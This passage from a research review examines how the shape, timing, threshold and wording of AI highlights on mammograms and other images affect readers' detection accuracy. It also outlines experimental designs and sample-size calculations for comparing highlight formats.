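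### Two predictions for heatmaps

One prediction is that people will search more after an empty heatmap than after an empty box. A box has a definite edge, so people know when they have finished checking it, whereas a heatmap fades out, so they may continue into the surrounding area. They may also check weaker patches elsewhere in the heatmap. More searching would mean a lower $s$ in the model.

The opposite prediction is that a heatmap will hold people's attention for longer and leave less of it for the rest of the image. The boxes in the chocolate experiments covered less than 1% of the mould. On a 14-by-14 Grad-CAM grid, a three-by-three patch would cover 4.6% of the mould and span about six bars side by side instead of two. People would have to check more chocolate before they could reject the highlight, which would leave less of their five seconds per mould for the rest. They might also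 take the blue areas to mean that nothing is wrong there.

Bright colour could make people stop searching early even if they don't trust the highlight. Moher (2021), as summarised in the 2024 paper, found that people ended their search sooner and missed more targets when a conspicuous item that was never the target appeared. The 2024 paper suggests that its thin red circles may have been less conspicuous than the red bars in Moher's experiment. A heatmap's filled red patch is arguably more like the bars.

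Which prediction is right may depend on how far the highlight is from the target. If a tumour lies just beyond the red centre, a fading border could lead the radiologist to it, whereas a tight box would exclude it. If the tumour is in the other lung, the fading border doesn't help, and a large bright patch could delay or prevent a search of that lung. The chocolate experiments tested only highlights far from the target, because the researchers never put a misplaced box within three bars of the fault in the same row.

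## Choosing, timing and testing a highlight

A designer choosing a highlight must first decide how precisely people need to know where the target is. People counting fish need only a point for each one. People judging a faint tumour need a region to examine. A pathologist checking whether a surgeon has removed a whole tumour needs its exact border.

Marking a target more precisely than the task needs can hurt performance. In the aquarium experiment, for example, people counted more accurately with dots than with boxes. The evidence for choosing the simplest adequate mark is limited, though, because it comes mainly from that one counting task. The 1993 circle experiments provide better evidence for enclosing a region with a line. An outline suits tasks that need an exact border, but only if the system has learned to trace borders. An outline drawn around a thresholded saliency map looks just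 as precise but can be badly wrong.

### Keeping the target visible

A thin line is the safer default for small, faint targets because a translucent colour lowers the contrast of whatever is under it. This advice is based more on how overlays work than on experiments. In the Seoul study by Hong and colleagues, adding colour to the outlines did not reduce the number of nodules trainees found.

A pathology tool described in *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* already marks suspicious regions with a plain circle, which stays hidden until the pathologist opens it from a menu. Its developers dropped heatmaps after advice from skin pathologists, to keep more of the slide visible. These choices are evidence of what experts wanted, but the preference surveys showed that preferences can be a poor guide to performance.

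A button that hides the highlight is easy to add and lets people inspect the tissue underneath, so it seems worth including with any format, though it helps only people who use it.

The colour or thickness of a line can show how confident the AI is, as a heatmap can. The experiments with graded marks support this moderately well, provided that stronger marks are more likely to be right. Using size to show confidence is riskier, because people could mistake a large mark for a large tumour.

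### The display threshold

Lowering the minimum score for displaying a highlight leaves fewer targets unmarked but adds false marks. The older mammography software that Gilbert and colleagues studied put at least one mark on 64% of the mammograms of women without cancer.

A 2026 eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, suggests that cancers the AI fails to mark hurt readers' accuracy more than false marks do. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a system that marked every region scoring at least 10 out of 100. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For the 14 healthy cases with false marks, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it.

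Both changes mean readers recalled fewer women, so they may simply have been stricter in the second round. The low scores could also have reassured them. One healthy mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something on it fell from six to two.

Chen's team recommends setting thresholds to avoid missed cancers without adding marks, since reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict in a given system because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds marks. A designer can reduce the conflict by changing when the marks appear.

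### Marks that appear on request

Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tested a system that hid its marks until a reader clicked on a suspicious spot. If the software had flagged that spot, it showed a score and an outline, coloured from red for high suspicion to yellow for low. Otherwise, it showed nothing. Readers could not display all the marks at once.

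Four screening radiologists and five other people trained to read mammograms judged 120 cases, with and without the system. Forty cases contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. The share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over recall rates from 0 to 10% among healthy women, rose from 25.1% to 34.8% with the system (p = 0.012). Reading time barely changed, from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds per case (p = 0.13).

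| Readers | Cancers located without marks | With marks on request | Seconds per case, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 70.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists. The radiologists improved less and took significantly longer, although only by about three seconds. They might have done better if the software had combined each radiologist's score with its own, because a weighted average of the two would have located 32.7% of cancers.

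On average, readers never opened half of the false marks. This allowed the researchers to set a low threshold that produced two false marks per healthy image, compared with the roughly 0.5 that was usual in clinics at the time. Hidden marks can't alert readers to a place they have overlooked, but of the 41 correct marks, readers left only 5 both unopened and unreported. Their main difficulty was interpreting what they saw, as it was for the radiologists in the early eye-tracking work.

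The experiment gives fairly good evidence that showing marks on request is better than showing none. It didn't compare this with showing the same coloured outlines from the start, and the software is now very old.

### At once or after a first reading

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) kept the same red boxes and varied their timing. In each of two experiments, 20 young adults with no experience of reading mammograms looked for cancers that the researcher had pasted into healthy images. They saw 1,000 images per condition, and 100 of these contained a cancer. The box was on the cancer in 60 of the cancer images, in the wrong place in 20 and absent in 20. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

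In the first experiment, the boxes appeared either with the image or only if people asked for them after giving an answer. People asked on 34% of trials. They missed more cancers when boxes were on request than when boxes appeared with the image (32% against 26%), but made fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, measured by d′, was almost identical in the two conditions.

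This low uptake suggests that optional highlights may often go unused. The users in Samulski and colleagues' study were much more active, but they were experienced readers trying out a new tool. Radiologists may disregard marks even when they appear automatically. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found that radiologists ignored more than two thirds of a system's prompts.

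The second experiment made the boxes compulsory. People either saw them with the image or answered once without them and again after seeing them. Overall, people missed 21% of cancers with the delayed boxes and 29% with the immediate ones, with no significant difference in false alarms. But when the box was correct, they missed 11% with the delay and 6% without it. Kunar suggests that people who had already answered "no cancer" were sometimes reluctant to change their minds.

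The delay helped with misplaced boxes, but perhaps not by helping people find the cancer. They took 1.3 seconds over their first answer and only 0.5 seconds over their second, so they can't have searched much more of the image. They may have assumed that the software had noticed something and answered "cancer" without finding it. This counted as a hit because they never had to indicate where the cancer was. Kunar recommends asking for the location in future.

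Whether a delay reduces misses also depends on how often the system is right. It raised misses by 5 percentage points when the box was correct. If the overall rates give equal weight to correct, misplaced and absent boxes, it lowered misses by an average of 14.5 points in the other two cases. With $m$ as the share of cancers that the system doesn't mark correctly, the effects cancel out when

$$5\,(1-m) = 14.5\,m, \quad \text{so} \quad m \approx 0.26$$

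If the overall rates count every cancer equally instead, the break-even point is about 15%. In the experiment, the system failed to mark 40% of the cancers. If a system failed to mark 10% and the boxes had the same effects, people would miss fewer cancers when the boxes appeared from the start. Kunar's recommendation that all clinics show marks after a first reading is therefore stronger than the experiment justifies.

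But a delayed highlight can work on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a German system in which radiologists first read the mammogram without marks. If a radiologist found nothing suspicious but the AI classified the mammogram as highly suspicious, the screen showed an alert and marked the region. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

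Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 and accepted it for 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, which is about one for every 11 alerts shown and 12% of all cancers found in the group. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with the alert and 30 seconds for other examinations that the AI had not tagged as normal, but the alerts were too rare to add much work overall.

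After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7, with no increase in recalls. The difference can't all be attributed to the delayed highlight, because two radiologists read every mammogram, so the second might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway, and the AI also tagged many examinations as normal in advance. Radiologists chose when to use the system, and nobody saw the same marks immediately. The result is good evidence that a delayed highlight is practical, but much weaker evidence that it is better than an immediate one.

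### Definite and tentative messages

Designers can also change the words that accompany a highlight. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested four versions of a message beside a mammogram, with no mark on the image. Between 36 and 39 students saw each version. The message for suspicious images was either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Two versions showed no message for the other images, and the remaining two showed "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

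Students missed the fewest cancers when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images. The four versions differed significantly in misses (p = 0.02) but not in false alarms (p = 0.83). Overall, d′ was higher with "present" than with "likely", while the criterion was about the same. So with the definite wording, students were better at telling images with cancer from those without, not just readier to report a cancer.

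It did make their answers depend more on the message. The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider with the definite wording, and also when every image had a message. Patterson and Kunar treat this gap as a measure of overreliance, but it widens both when people miss more unflagged cancers and when they find more flagged ones.

The advantage of "Cancer Present" is hard to explain, because both wordings carried the same information. It may be exaggerated, because students who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. The researchers could not say why.

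Designers should hesitate to copy the winning message, "Cancer Present". The system flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so the message was true only 18% of the time when it appeared. Cancer is much rarer in practice, so the message would be false even more often. "Suspicious area" would avoid the false statement, but it still needs testing.

Timing and wording deserve at least as much attention as shape, partly because they are easier to change than the model behind the highlight. Delaying the boxes changed misses by 8 percentage points in Kunar's experiment, while adding colour to the outlines in the Seoul study changed detection by 3.6 points. The people and tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

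### An experiment that separates shape from information

An experiment that could decide between the three views would cross three shapes (box, outline and heatmap) with two kinds of information (binary and graded). Each of the six displays would sometimes be correct, sometimes misplaced and sometimes absent. Heatmaps may help people reject wrong advice. In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, adding heatmaps to deliberately wrong AI recommendations roughly halved the share of cases in which the recommendations misled radiologists, to about 17%, though a box might have had the same effect.

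The software would generate all six displays from the same regions and calibrated probabilities. In the graded versions, only colour would show the probability of a target. The heatmap would be a soft-edged patch that faded the same way in both versions, so that only the graded one showed probability.

The marks would also have to cover equal areas. A tight box covers more tissue than an outline, so the software should shrink the box or enlarge the outline. The size of a mark also must not depend on the strength of the evidence, or the effects of the two would be impossible to separate. In the software that Gilbert and colleagues studied, stronger evidence produced larger marks.

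Matching contrast is harder. The researchers could adjust the colours until people noticed all three shapes equally fast on a plain background, but the heatmap, unlike the lines, would still cover the target. An extra condition with the heatmap on a small copy beside the image would show how much covering the target matters.

Each person should use one display for a long block of images before changing to another. When no highlight appears, box and heatmap systems look the same, so any difference in how people respond has to come from what they have learned to expect. A block without AI would provide the baseline.

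In a test, targets should be about as rare as they are in real work. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar cites, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Time limits should be realistic too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgments for wrong AI advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

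People would mark the location of each target and rate their confidence. The researchers could then calculate d′ and the criterion, excluding hits in the wrong place. They should calculate d′ separately for images with and without a highlight, comparing hits with false alarms on healthy images from the same group.

They would also record time and gaze. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* provides suitable measures for mammograms: how soon the eyes reach the cancer, how long they stay there and how much of the breast lies within 2.5 degrees of a fixation.

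### How many readings it would take

In Seoul, trainees detected 63.9% of abnormalities with outlines and 66.8% with heatmaps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each format needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.639(0.361)+0.668(0.332)\,]}{(0.668-0.639)^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

independent judgments of images with a target. If 10% of images contain one, that means 42,000 readings per format. At 1% it means 420,000. The entire AI group in the German screening study contained only 1,679 detected cancers.

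Repeated measures, in which the same people judge the same images in both formats, can reduce these numbers because targets that are easy in one format tend to be easy in the other, and those shared differences cancel out. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the paired answers, the required number falls from $n$ to about $n(1-\rho)$. The p-value of 0.043 in the Seoul study implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would reduce the requirement from 4,200 judgments per format to about 1,700, still more than the 885 the study had.

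More answers from the same few people can't replace more people, though. Suppose heatmaps help by 2.9 percentage points on average, but the benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if every reader judged an unlimited number of images, the experiment would need about

$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 5}{2.9}\right)^2 \approx 23$$

readers to show that the benefit extends beyond those taking part.

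Giving each format to a different group is much less efficient. If each person judges 100 targets and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of $1 + 99 \times 0.05$, or nearly six, to about 25,000 judgments from 250 people per format. The analysis should account for variation between readers and between images, as the multireader multicase method does.

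Studying misplaced highlights requires a separate sample-size calculation. Distinguishing a hit rate of 50% from one of 60% takes about 385 independent judgments per format. But if 10% of images have a target and 10% of those have a misplaced highlight, only one image in 100 provides such a judgment, so each format would need about 38,500 readings. Researchers could sensibly start with students and more frequent targets, drop the displays that clearly do badly, and then test the remaining two or three with professionals at realistic frequencies.

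### What each view predicts

| Result | Shape changes what people see | Accuracy and task matter most | Style changes meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct highlight | Higher d′ with boxes and outlines, mainly for small targets among lookalikes | Nearly equal d′ with every shape | Similar d′, but different criteria |
| Graded instead of binary | Differences between shapes remain | Similar gain with every shape, if the grades are reliable | Gain depends on how readily people understand the grading |
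| Misplaced highlight | Closed lines keep more gaze away from the target | Large loss, about equal for every shape | Smaller loss with a fading edge if the target is just beyond it |
| Absent highlight | Little difference between shapes | Equal loss, larger with systems people trust | Loss depends on whether people think a blank area is safe |

To test the sceptical prediction that shape makes little difference, the researchers should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, such as 2 percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. This would take more judgments than detecting the 2.9-point difference reported from Seoul.

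An experiment could test whether the formats differ because people misread them or because a closed line helps people pick out the tumour itself. Half the participants would first learn exactly what the colours and borders stand for. This lesson should shrink the differences if misreading causes them, but a perceptual advantage should remain even when everyone understands the display.
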